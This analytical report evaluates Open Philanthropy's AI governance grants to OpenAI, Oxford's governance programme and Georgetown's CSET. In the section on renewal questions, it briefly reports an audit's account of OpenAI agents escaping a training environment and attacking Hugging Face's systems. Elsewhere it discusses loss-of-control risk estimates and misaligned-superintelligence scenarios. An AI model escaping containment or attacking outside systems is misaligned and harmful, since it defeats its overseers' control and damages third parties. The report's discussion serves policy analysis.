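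The crisis matters for the grant because it tested the power that a board seat was supposed to give. The directors used their legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last, because the staff and the main investor could rebuild the company elsewhere. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had written about the advantages of a board seat without discussing whether the board could control the laboratory in a dispute. The board might have been able to do so then, since OpenAI had no investors and its staff had no valuable shares to protect.

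The following May, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that "self-governance mechanisms like those employed by OpenAI will not suffice", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. They wanted government regulation instead. Karnofsky's view moved in the same direction, though less far. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he said he was less positive about unusual governance structures than he used to be. He had favoured them partly because few other ideas seemed solid at the time.

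### OpenAI's governance in 2026

OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake worth about $130 billion, according to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). By the end of that year its holdings were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is roughly 40 times what Open Philanthropy had ever helped its main funders give away. Musk asked a court to undo the reorganisation and remove Altman, but in May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims.

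Critics doubt that the foundation exercises much independent control. *OpenAI Report Card*, an audit from autumn 2026, points out that nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, where they have duties to investors. One of the two exceptions is Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee on safety and security.

The other is Paul Christiano, identified in the 2017 disclosure as Karnofsky's housemate. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him in September 2026, and he also joined Kolter's committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. His role is close to the one Karnofsky took on in 2017, but he has no vote on the company's board. Open Philanthropy had obtained Karnofsky's place with a donation. Christiano got his because OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required it to add a director from outside the company's board, and because he had technical expertise,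 having led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined the board because he thought OpenAI could still reduce it significantly.

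### The renewal questions

In 2017 Open Philanthropy listed questions for judging the partnership. The easiest to answer was whether OpenAI would still be one of the few leading AI research groups. OpenAI was still one of them when the grant ended in 2020, and it remains one now. KTVU put its value at $852 billion in 2026. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for picking it out in early 2017, when OpenAI was little more than a year old.

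Staff also planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that influence on a board is hard to establish and that he was unsure what he could legally share. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky described helping with governance at "a crucial early time". Neither gave an example of a decision that would have gone differently without Karnofsky.

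OpenAI did do alignment research in these years. Christiano's team helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers. But Christiano already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so the research is poor evidence of Karnofsky's influence. The method also helped make ChatGPT a successful product, which makes it harder to count purely as a gain for safety.

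Open Philanthropy's staff were also confident that they and OpenAI's leaders agreed about the risks. Later events have undermined this judgment more than any of their others about the grant. Two of Karnofsky's main advisers from 2016, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and a former Open Philanthropy analyst later voted to dismiss Altman. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, the funder announced that Karnofsky himself was leaving for a think tank. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

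He still believed in working inside a leading laboratory. He told 80,000 Hours that such a company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, test policies that regulators might later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. But he now put more weight on choosing the right company. He suggested that eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety should join the most responsible company they can find, and only one or two should join a company that worries them. He had the impression that people who had joined a company that worried them felt worse about how it had gone.

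Karnofsky has a large financial interest in this argument through his wife's shares in Anthropic. His interviewer estimated the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate" and said people should not simply trust him.

Open Philanthropy's test for renewing the grant was whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing the risks, or Karnofsky's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. In 2023 Karnofsky rejected the claim that OpenAI was a negative force, but that falls well short of showing that it was a significant positive one. The later evidence is mixed at best. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved over roughly two years, and describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of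 another company, Hugging Face. On the public record, the grant meets neither condition. Karnofsky may have had successes on the board that he cannot disclose, but an outsider has no reason to assume them.

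## The case for research before policy: Oxford's governance of AI programme

The usefulness of Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board depended on the quality of his ideas about what OpenAI should do, and almost nobody had firm answers to the biggest questions about AI policy. Open Philanthropy therefore also paid scholars to work out which policies would help before anyone campaigned for them. It did this mainly through Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who moved to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and built an AI governance programme there. The programme is now an independent organisation called GovAI.

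### Sign uncertainty

The case for doing research before policy rests on sign uncertainty. In his 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser wrote that he often could not tell whether achieving a goal in AI policy would do good or harm. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* gives a cheaper malaria vaccine as an example of a possible intermediate goal in global health, where the main doubt is whether anyone can make it.

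He illustrated this with a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some benefit, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, leaving a 40% chance of achieving nothing, its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units. The cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm.

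The price rises steeply as the two chances get closer together. The first two rows below give Muehlhauser's figures, and the rest extend his example.

| Chance of 100 units of benefit | Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 38% | 2 | $500,000 |

Open Philanthropy wanted a minimum amount of good per dollar, so it could turn down a goal even if it was probably beneficial on balance. Muehlhauser wrote that he ran into this problem more often in AI governance than in grants for technical alignment work.

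In his example, tighter American and European regulation might help less careful countries catch up. Whether the regulation is worth that risk depends partly on how far ahead the regulated developers are. A company with a five-year lead can spend a year on extra testing and stay ahead, but one with a six-month lead may fall behind a less careful rival.

He also considered speeding up AI development in general. Faster economic growth might make politics less zero-sum, but faster progress would leave less time to develop and test safeguards. Much depends on when safety work can be done. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, an early set of slides, Dafoe considered that safety might add anything from 10% to 1,000% to the cost of development, and asked whether researchers could do the work alongside development or only at the start or the end. If most of it has to wait until an advanced system exists,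 a few months' delay then could help more than years of delay beforehand.

Research is worth paying for if it might show in advance whether a grant will help or harm. If researchers could say for certain how the grant with a 20% chance of harm would turn out, the funder would make it only in the 40% of cases where it helps. The funder would expect 40 units of benefit and spend $400,000 on average, so it could pay the researchers another $1.6 million before the cost per unit rose to $50,000 again. If they had only a 10% chance of finding the answer, their work would be worth a tenth as much, or $160,000. One answer might guide many grants, which makes research more valuable than this. Delay makes it less valuable, because a policy that was achievable in 2018 might no longer be by the time the answer arrives.

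Muehlhauser began his post with a case in which research led quickly to policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter presented its report on the Soviet arsenal to a group of senators that November, and two of them introduced a law the same year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. The resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser used the example only to show that governing a technology can matter a great deal. Carter had an easier task than Dafoe, though, because everyone already agreed that warheads should be kept away from terrorists, and he only needed a workable way to do it. AI researchers still had to work out what goal to pursue.

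### The grants to Dafoe and his institute

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale totalling $299,320. They paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and for Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance for the part of the next year that he would spend in Oxford. In 2018 Open Philanthropy added £323,646 ($429,770) for the same research at Oxford.

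The institute received much more. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $1,995,425 that March. FHI planned to put £1 million of it, about 62%, into its reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.3 million. It depended on academic grants that arrived irregularly, and larger reserves would let it offer people jobs without waiting for the result of its next application. The rest would pay for junior staff.

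Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no other group with a focus and record comparable to FHI's on strategic questions about AI risk. They thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis of the subject so far. But they noted that FHI had little experience of policy analysis or advocacy, and that its limited expertise in machine learning might damage its credibility or cause it to miss important points. Inexperience in advocacy was a small drawback for a group that planned to do research first. The technical weakness was more serious, because the answers to questions such as how long safety work will take depend on how the technology works.

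The July 2018 awards to FHI, worth up to £13.4 million, also covered biosecurity and broad thinking about humanity's future. Open Philanthropy listed hiring and retaining staff for Dafoe's programme among the largest expenses but did not publish the amount. It also disclosed that FHI had spent part of its earlier grants on the programme.

If 35% of the 2017 and 2018 awards to FHI went to AI governance, which is Muehlhauser's upper limit, they provided about $5 million for it, and the gifts for Dafoe's work bring the total to $5.7 million. If almost none of the FHI money went to governance, the total is close to the $729,000 that Open Philanthropy gave specifically for Dafoe's work. Even the higher total is about a tenth of the 2019 grant to Georgetown. The argument for doing research first may have persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff, but they spent most of their governance money outside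 Oxford.

### What the programme studied

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) is a long research agenda for the field. Dafoe finished the first draft in July 2017, the month of the Yale gifts. He asked readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could produce superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, possibly in cyber-operations, persuasion, strategy or AI research. The laboratory would not know which abilities would come first, how hard it would be to make them safe, or how to release them. Dafoe wanted researchers to prepare advice for this situation, in which a seat on OpenAI's board would also have mattered most.

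He described four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could let a small elite hold on to power without the public's consent, and make a totalitarian government very hard to remove.
- AI could help cause a war between great powers. A country might attack first because it expected to lose its advantage, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
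- Someone could build a superhuman system whose goals conflict with human values. Dafoe thought this more likely if laboratories or countries were racing, because safety takes time and money.
- Even without a sudden disaster, competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value in order to stay powerful.

Economists would call all of these externalities, harms that fall mostly on people other than those who cause them. These harms would also cross borders and generations, so no company or government has enough reason to prevent them on its own. Dafoe thought the right institutions might be close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. Without such institutions, he suspected "nothing short of a technical miracle" might be enough. MIRI had started from nearly the opposite view, that the decisive work was mathematical.

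The agenda divides the field into three parts, which Dafoe explained by comparing governance to planning a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI might be able to do, how quickly it might improve with more computing power, data and talent, and what it would take to make AI safe. Research on AI politics deals with the conflicting aims of the people involved, like those of a city's developers and residents. It includes inequality, public opinion, relations between governments and companies, and how an international race might start or end. Research on ideal governance is like drawing up the city's master plan. It covers the institutions that people would choose to build if they could cooperate.

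Some of its questions bear directly on Muehlhauser's examples. Dafoe asked how much it matters if the leading developer is far ahead, which could help decide whether regulation is safe. He also asked how much time and money safety work would need late in development, which affects whether faster progress is dangerous. A funder with answers to both could have used them to judge several intermediate goals.

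But the agenda does not put these questions ahead of the others. Dafoe warned readers not to expect strong advice about priorities, and suggested that they begin with whatever ideas "most grab you". He also used a broader definition of transformative AI than Open Philanthropy did, covering any AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He hoped this would connect the field with scholars who study less extreme effects, though he saw that it might draw attention away from the most important effects. Although this breadth was a good way to attract people to a new subject, it was poorly suited to getting a funder the few answers it most needed.

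The agenda also did little to ease Karnofsky's worry about an echo chamber, since the people Dafoe thanked for their help included Karnofsky himself, Muehlhauser and Dewey, along with Amodei, Yudkowsky and Danzig.

By the end of 2018, GovAI had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and counted more than ten research outputs for the year. Jeffrey Ding, one of its researchers, compared China's AI capabilities with those of other countries and examined its national strategy. His work was relevant to Muehlhauser's worry about regulation, since China was an obvious candidate to benefit if Western rules slowed Western companies. Another paper considered whether attackers or defenders gain more as both sides invest more in a conflict. A report by Miles Brundage and many others recommended ways to forecast and prevent malicious uses of AI, and more than 50 news outlets covered it.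 These were useful contributions to a young subject, but they were not yet enough to show whether a particular law would do more good than harm.

Other funders also contributed. A $276,000 grant, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), supported work on Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to check that countries keep their agreements, and the strategic properties of AI systems. Dafoe's proposal said the need for new institutions had inspired "very little academic work" so far, a fair argument for funding almost any competent researcher in the field.

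### Whether research put off action

Dafoe thought time was limited. His agenda cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10% chance that AI would be better than humans at every task within a decade, and 25% within two, though he warned that such forecasts were unreliable. The abstract of his talk at Stanford's CISAC, *Governing the AI Revolution*, says that solutions are needed by an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". If the deadline was close, waiting for research could leave too little time to act. There was also a danger that uncertainty would become a permanent excuse for waiting.

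In 2020 Muehlhauser still had no concrete list of intermediate goals. By 2021 he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and he reported very little agreement about which were beneficial on balance. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had enough experience to have a view. He and others had tried to find answers in that time, but he was not sure they had made much progress.

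He blamed three bottlenecks for the difficulty of finding good grants. He estimated that perhaps only a few thousand people in the world shared the longtermist outlook, and fewer still could contribute to AI policy. Open Philanthropy could have paid others to pursue well-chosen goals, but it did not know which goals to choose. It also found it hard to define research projects that would help it choose if the researchers did not look at AI from a longtermist perspective. Each problem made the others worse, because the research that might have let Open Philanthropy work with more people depended on the few it already had.

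This is strong evidence that the chance of a clear answer was low, and the value of research depends most on that chance. Muehlhauser's list of the research since 2015 that he had found most informative is also discouraging for GovAI. It includes forecasts of AI progress by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, work on the computer chip industry at Georgetown, and Hanson's book, but no GovAI publication. However, people can learn a lot from research without coming to agree, and Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy did not need a consensus before it acted.

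One policy adviser thought Muehlhauser was exaggerating the difficulty. The adviser proposed making sure that people with influence over AI were well equipped to make good decisions, which led to specific policies such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI. Muehlhauser replied that private work of this kind had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree, and that some people doubted the goal would matter much. But the proposal leaves the choice of policy to officials who may know more later, so there is much less uncertainty about whether it would do harm. His reply did not address this advantage.

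Open Philanthropy approached governments without waiting for the research. It funded the Wilson Center's seminars in the same month as the large FHI awards, and Georgetown six months later. It mostly held back from campaigns for particular laws. Whether that caution was a mistake depends on which laws it might have backed, and according to Muehlhauser, his colleagues could not have agreed on them.

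### The 2022 survey

In 2022 Open Philanthropy commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to survey the field more systematically. In October and November, it invited 229 people whom it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and what other goals they would suggest. Respondents also described their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI well, and estimated when such AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe.

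Rethink Priorities left the results out of its public announcement and put a summary in an online folder instead. It asked readers to follow a policy on sharing the folder's contents. People at first had to request access, but the team later opened the folder to anyone with the link. These restrictions limited how much the findings could contribute to public debate about AI policy.

Rethink Priorities chose respondents already familiar with longtermist AI governance, so their answers could not show whether the field as a whole was mistaken. Some respondents probably also hoped for grants, which gave them reason to favour goals close to their own work. A survey also cannot supply evidence that its respondents lack. One critic argued that finding good intermediate goals requires careful reasoning backwards from the desired outcome, and that asking for opinions is no substitute. This criticism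 seems right about the answers, but the list of 53 options was still useful to newcomers, and at least two training programmes added the report to their reading lists.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just as the survey period ended. A member of the team later regretted, in a comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, that the survey preceded ChatGPT and other events that opened new opportunities for policy. Average expert opinion in October 2022 was a poor guide to what governments would consider a year later.

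### From uncertainty to twelve ideas

In April 2023, Muehlhauser finally published a list of goals, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He suggested, among other things, licences for developing the most capable AI models, tracking of advanced chips, independent safety tests, incident reports, and ways to shut down large computing clusters in an emergency. He wrote that much had changed in two years and that many people were now asking him for such ideas. But he warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do harm on balance. He said the views were his own and disclosed that he was an unpaid director of Anthropic with no shares in it.

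This looks like a partial retreat from putting research first, since demand for policies had grown faster than confidence in them. Yet a footnote in the same post contains perhaps the best evidence for caution. A funder who began campaigning in 2022 for subsidies for American chip factories, on Muehlhauser's advice, would have been working against his judgement by 2023. He had weakly favoured those subsidies and public funding for AI research a year earlier, but recent analyses led him to expect, again weakly, that such policies would do net harm because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner. More analysis could change his mind back.

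People agreed much more readily about what companies should do. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports on a GovAI survey of 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* says the researchers invited 92 people to respond to 50 statements about good practice. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, and they overwhelmingly supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside audits. These practices seem less likely to backfire than a national law, because a company that tests its model first may lose some time and money but is less likely to shift AI development to a more reckless country. However, the respondents were judging what laboratories should do, and many of these practices could raise the same doubts as other laws if a government made them compulsory.

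Those doubts persist. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a recent guest post for AI Futures Project, Marsh finds it hard to tell which policies would help, because some attractive proposals fail when he traces their effects through detailed scenarios. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building their ability to act later. Like the research-first position, this approach aims to keep options open, but it puts more of the effort into preparing governments.

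### The end of the institute and the growth of GovAI

Placing the programme in a university carried a risk that Open Philanthropy had not listed among its reservations in 2017. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, according to FHI's closing statement. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. In the statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" from the faculty, which may have seen the dispute differently.

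The freeze may also have kept FHI from using all of its 2018 funding. Part of that award depended on successful hiring, and by January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed only about 69% of the maximum, using the exchange rate from its 2018 gift for Dafoe.

GovAI was not closed because it had left the university in 2021 to become a nonprofit. In its annual report, GovAI (2026) nevertheless called 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization", apparently because another charity had handled its finances until then. It moved its main office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. Its spending almost doubled to $11.9 million, more than twice the highest estimate of what Open Philanthropy gave for governance work at Yale and FHI between 2017 and 2019. Coefficient Giving is still one of its main funders. Its board includes Helen Toner and Tasha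 McCauley, two of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman.

GovAI's research is now much more specific than the 2018 agenda. In one report, Luca Righetti estimated that a given improvement in AI's ability to help novices make pathogens and plan attacks might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, though he stressed how uncertain the figures were. Another GovAI researcher, Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. For 2026, GovAI planned to study how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the European Union, and what happens when AI automates AI research.

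## The case for advising governments: Georgetown's security and technology centre

In 2018, GovAI's researchers were still asking what the rules for AI should be, though they later helped to write some. In January 2019, before that question was settled and six months after its large awards to Oxford, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University in Washington for a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The centre would advise officials on how new technologies affect national and international security, starting with AI.

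Muehlhauser (2019), who investigated the grant, announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) described it as Open Philanthropy's largest to date. Much of its size came from its length. CSET received $11 million a year for five years, compared with OpenAI's $10 million a year for three. Staff said that a new centre needs a long commitment to get started, and that Open Philanthropy still gave less each year to work on AI than to global health or scientific research.

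### The argument for the grant

Staff expected that if AI kept improving quickly, people would call on governments to act on it more and more often. They thought large funding decisions or regulation could greatly change both the benefits and the risks of AI. The effects would depend on details that staff could not foresee in 2019, so they did not try to choose the policies themselves. They wanted officials to have good advice when the decisions came.

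Officials often lacked the information they needed to make decisions about technology. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, CSET's founding director said that policymakers' interest in AI had grown for four years and that think tanks had struggled to keep up. When he worked in government, he had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should defend against. He usually had less data and analysis than he wanted, and sometimes he had too little time or could not reach the right experts.

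Open Philanthropy still needed someone whose advice officials would listen to. Its staff had money but little standing in the Pentagon, whereas Matheny had run a research agency inside the American intelligence community. Staff thought they were unlikely to see a better chance for some time.

Helen Toner, one of CSET's founders, gave Wiblin and Harris an example of how an adviser might help without a detailed plan. In one biographer's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Robert Kennedy influenced the American response because he thought more about civilians than the others in the room did. Toner admitted the example was grandiose, but she thought people who understood the technology could often improve a decision slightly by bringing up something others had overlooked.

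Muehlhauser was reluctant to back particular policies because he was unsure whether they would help or harm. This approach partly avoids that problem, because well-informed officials should choose better whichever policy turns out to be right. But information also helps people pursue the goals they already have, so an official who wants above all to stay ahead of China can use good data on Chinese AI to race harder. The grant's success therefore depended on changing officials' concerns as well as informing them.

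### Superiority and security

For this part of the argument, Open Philanthropy drew on *Technology Roulette* (2018), the report it had paid Richard Danzig to revise and promote through the Center for a New American Security.

The American military seeks technological superiority over every potential adversary, partly to deter attacks. Danzig accepted the reasons for this but argued that superiority is not the same as security. Deterrence can influence someone deciding whether to attack, but it doesn't prevent machine failures or what he called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system and cannot be found in any one of its parts.

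If two countries each installed software that raised the military alert level whenever the other country raised its own, one false alarm could lead to full mobilisation within minutes, even if both programs worked as intended. Danzig's historical example was the First World War, which he thought emerged from the way countries had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy's staff were thinking of arms races and of "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits.

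Danzig thought that pursuing superiority would increase these risks. Other countries usually copy a new technology soon after someone invents it, and they may spend less on safety. As the number of systems grows, the number of pairs that might interact badly grows faster. Ten systems that can all affect one another form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190.

The Pentagon usually reassured people that a person would always have the final say over lethal force. Danzig expected little from this, because a decision would probably reach the operator too late, according to Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can’t Control AI* (2018). He wanted engineers to build in safeguards from the start, as they had with nuclear weapons. He also wanted the United States to plan for accidents and to help its opponents avoid theirs, because a pathogen or an AI system that escaped another country's control could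 harm Americans too. He proposed doing this through agreed reporting systems, shared contingency plans and treaties.

Danzig conceded that nobody could reliably estimate these risks. Falling behind might be more dangerous than the accidents, so his argument cannot show that the United States should give up any of its lead. It does support the more modest conclusion that a military which prepares intensively for attacks should prepare much more for accidents. That was enough for Open Philanthropy, whose staff feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly would make the worst risks from AI more likely. But the staff disclosed in a footnote that they had funded the promotion of the report they were citing, so Danzig's agreement with them was not independent support for the grant.

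### Matheny and the founding team

From 2015 to 2018 Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for American intelligence agencies. He also co-chaired the task force that wrote the government's 2016 strategy for AI research, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. He sat on a national security commission on AI that Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy's staff asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about him, and concluded that these leaders respected him and thought him well informed.

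Other former officials could have passed that test, but Matheny also shared much of the funder's outlook. He had worked for years in global health and had co-founded New Harvest, a research institute for growing animal products from cells. Staff thought he was unusually attentive to the dangers of new technology and, like them, wanted to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They needed an adviser who was interested in accidents and also had a government record, because officials might have ignored someone without that record. Staff thought Matheny combined the two "to a unique degree".

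The people staff consulted about Matheny were a useful check, because many of them presumably had no ties to effective altruism. But they spoke on condition of anonymity, so outsiders could not assess their opinions. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* later recommended CSET to donors, mainly because of Matheny's abilities. This endorsement adds little, because it relied on research by current and former Open Philanthropy staff, and Founders Pledge had received grants from Open Philanthropy. The same page shows that Matheny had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so he was less of an outsider than his government career suggests.

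Open Philanthropy's own account of the grant makes it hard to imagine the funder giving $55 million to a new think tank under a director it knew less well than Matheny. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, makes the stronger claim that CSET exists only because of Matheny. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), he argued that the funders had paid no attention to the security risks of China's rapid progress in AI until someone they trusted persuaded them. This goes too far, since Open Philanthropy's staff were already discussing military AI in 2015 and began funding Danzig in 2017. Without Matheny, they might have found some other way to reach security officials.

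Matheny recruited several people who had worked for the agencies that CSET hoped to advise:

- Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security and had also worked at IARPA.
- William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's centre for open sources.
- Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans and operations for cyber policy at the Pentagon.
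- Jamie Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, had served at the State Department and the National Security Council.

Toner became director of strategy after nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of Dafoe's programme. Tessa Baker, who had consulted for several federal agencies, ran operations. Ben Buchanan, who taught at Georgetown and researched cybersecurity and statecraft, became a faculty fellow. Matheny also hired people who had worked on strategy at DeepMind and on policy at OpenAI.

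The location also mattered, because Matheny wanted offices close to the Capitol, where staff could meet legislators easily. Georgetown's School of Foreign Service already trained many of the people who go into diplomacy and intelligence. When Toner and her colleagues said they wanted a whole organisation for emerging technology and security, some people asked whether that meant about four people, but the centre had about 30 by July 2019.

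### The reservations and the warning from 2016

Staff listed several doubts about the grant. The risks and benefits of advanced AI were still speculative, so it might be too early to give officials useful advice. Any new organisation would run into unforeseen problems. Matheny might leave, in which case they would need to reconsider their support. They also worried that CSET would draw official attention to AI and so lead to premature, harmful regulation.

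Karnofsky had raised the same worry about regulation in 2016. Spending $55 million to interest security officials in AI conflicts with that worry less than it seems to. Karnofsky had expected officials to take an interest in AI anyway, and wanted to fund credible analysts for that reason. Staff also believed that CSET shared their caution and would communicate carefully.

CSET's early advice supports this, as it showed the sort of restraint that Open Philanthropy had hoped to fund. In June 2019 Toner testified before a commission that advises Congress on the security risks of economic ties with China. The commissioners were used to thinking about rockets and aircraft, whose designs a country can try to keep secret. Toner told them that AI was much more general and that researchers shared nearly all their advances online, so a policy of trying to keep it within American borders would be a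 mistake. She later suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any proposal to see whether the proposal still made sense.

The five-year term also helped with a problem in Karnofsky's plan, that a funder has little reason to keep paying analysts who recommend doing nothing. CSET's researchers could advise against action without losing their jobs the next year. Murdick later said the funding let them work on the most important topics without having to meet short-term targets.

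But defence and intelligence officials are more likely to buy AI for their own use, or try to keep it from rivals, than to regulate civilian AI. The greater danger was that CSET would help them pursue the superiority that Danzig had warned about. Matheny described three initial lines of research at CSET. One compared the AI capabilities of different countries, and another dealt with attracting talent and protecting knowledge from theft. Only the third, on how AI interacts with other strategic technologies, covered how rivals could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

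CSET had a good reason to study competition, because officials were asking about it. The questions that the commission sent Toner in advance matched reports her colleagues were already drafting, and officials soon stop listening to an adviser who ignores such questions. Matheny also told Georgetown that AI's brittleness worried him more than its power, since an undergraduate could break or fool most of the systems then in use. CSET later published a series of papers on AI safety and a brief on AI accidents. Even so, Open Philanthropy had justified the grant largely by the risks of seeking superiority, and much of CSET's early work was about how to measure and keep superiority.

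The caution about regulation did not last. In a 2025 article in *The Hill*, excerpted in CSET's annual report (CSET, 2026), three of the centre's analysts argued that Congress would harm both innovation and national security if it stopped states from regulating AI. This did not contradict Open Philanthropy's staff, who had thought only that regulation might be premature in 2019.

CSET's *Funding Policy* describes the centre as nonpartisan and says it does not lobby for specific actions, though its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. Toner told ChinaTalk that staff seek out the relevant policymakers, brief them and work with their teams on legislation. This is normal for a think tank, but a legislator who receives such help may not notice much difference between analysis and advocacy.

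### Data, China and chips

Murdick's data team became the core of CSET. It collects records of scientific publications, patents, investments and jobs, and uses them to compare what different countries can do. Much of the work is tedious. For example, the team must get a computer to count "DeepMind" and "Google London" as parts of Google, or its totals for each company will be wrong. Toner said the team now uses language models for this, after checking their answers, and gets far better results than before.

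The centre also hired people who can read Chinese sources, and combined their work with the data. In 2025 its researchers analysed about 2,800 contracts in which China's armed forces bought AI-related goods and services. The largest contracts went to state-owned companies, but most went to private companies and universities outside the traditional defence industry. Official Chinese strategy documents already showed that Beijing wanted civilian companies to help the military, and the contracts show which ones it was paying.

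Computer chips were another early subject. CSET published a paper on why AI chips matter about a year before chip shortages became front-page news, and by 2020 it was writing about export controls on chips. Its online Supply Chain Explorer shows the stages of chip production and where China still lags. Chips suited a centre that had warned against trying to restrict the spread of AI, because governments can control exports of hardware much more easily than exports of algorithms.

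Toner's favourite examples of useful work are modest. When the Biden administration considered limiting American investment in foreign technology, CSET's staff asked how it would enforce the limits and whether it had the necessary data. Another time, an agency told CSET that it had used a short explainer on the differences between generative AI, large language models and foundation models to decide which term to use in an influential document. Officials also like that CSET's research is public, since they can send a colleague a link, whereas classified reports are hard to share.

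Funding from other sources broadened CSET's work. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* records a $2 million grant from November 2019 for two years of research on AI and cybersecurity, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations. Toner also ran a CSET programme that gave out several million dollars for technical research, such as a Stanford study of how to measure the reliability of machine-learning systems.

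In 2024 the centre produced 93 publications, held 20 events and gave 200 briefings, according to CSET (2024). That is nearly four briefings a week, which suggests steady demand, though officials can ignore the briefings they attend.

### Renewal after Matheny left

Matheny stayed for about two years. In March 2021 President Biden appointed him to senior technology posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office, as Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported. Murdick replaced him. Open Philanthropy gave the centre more money shortly before Matheny left, and much more afterwards.

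| Award date | Amount | Director at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Matheny |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Matheny |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Murdick |
| Total | $101,920,000 | |

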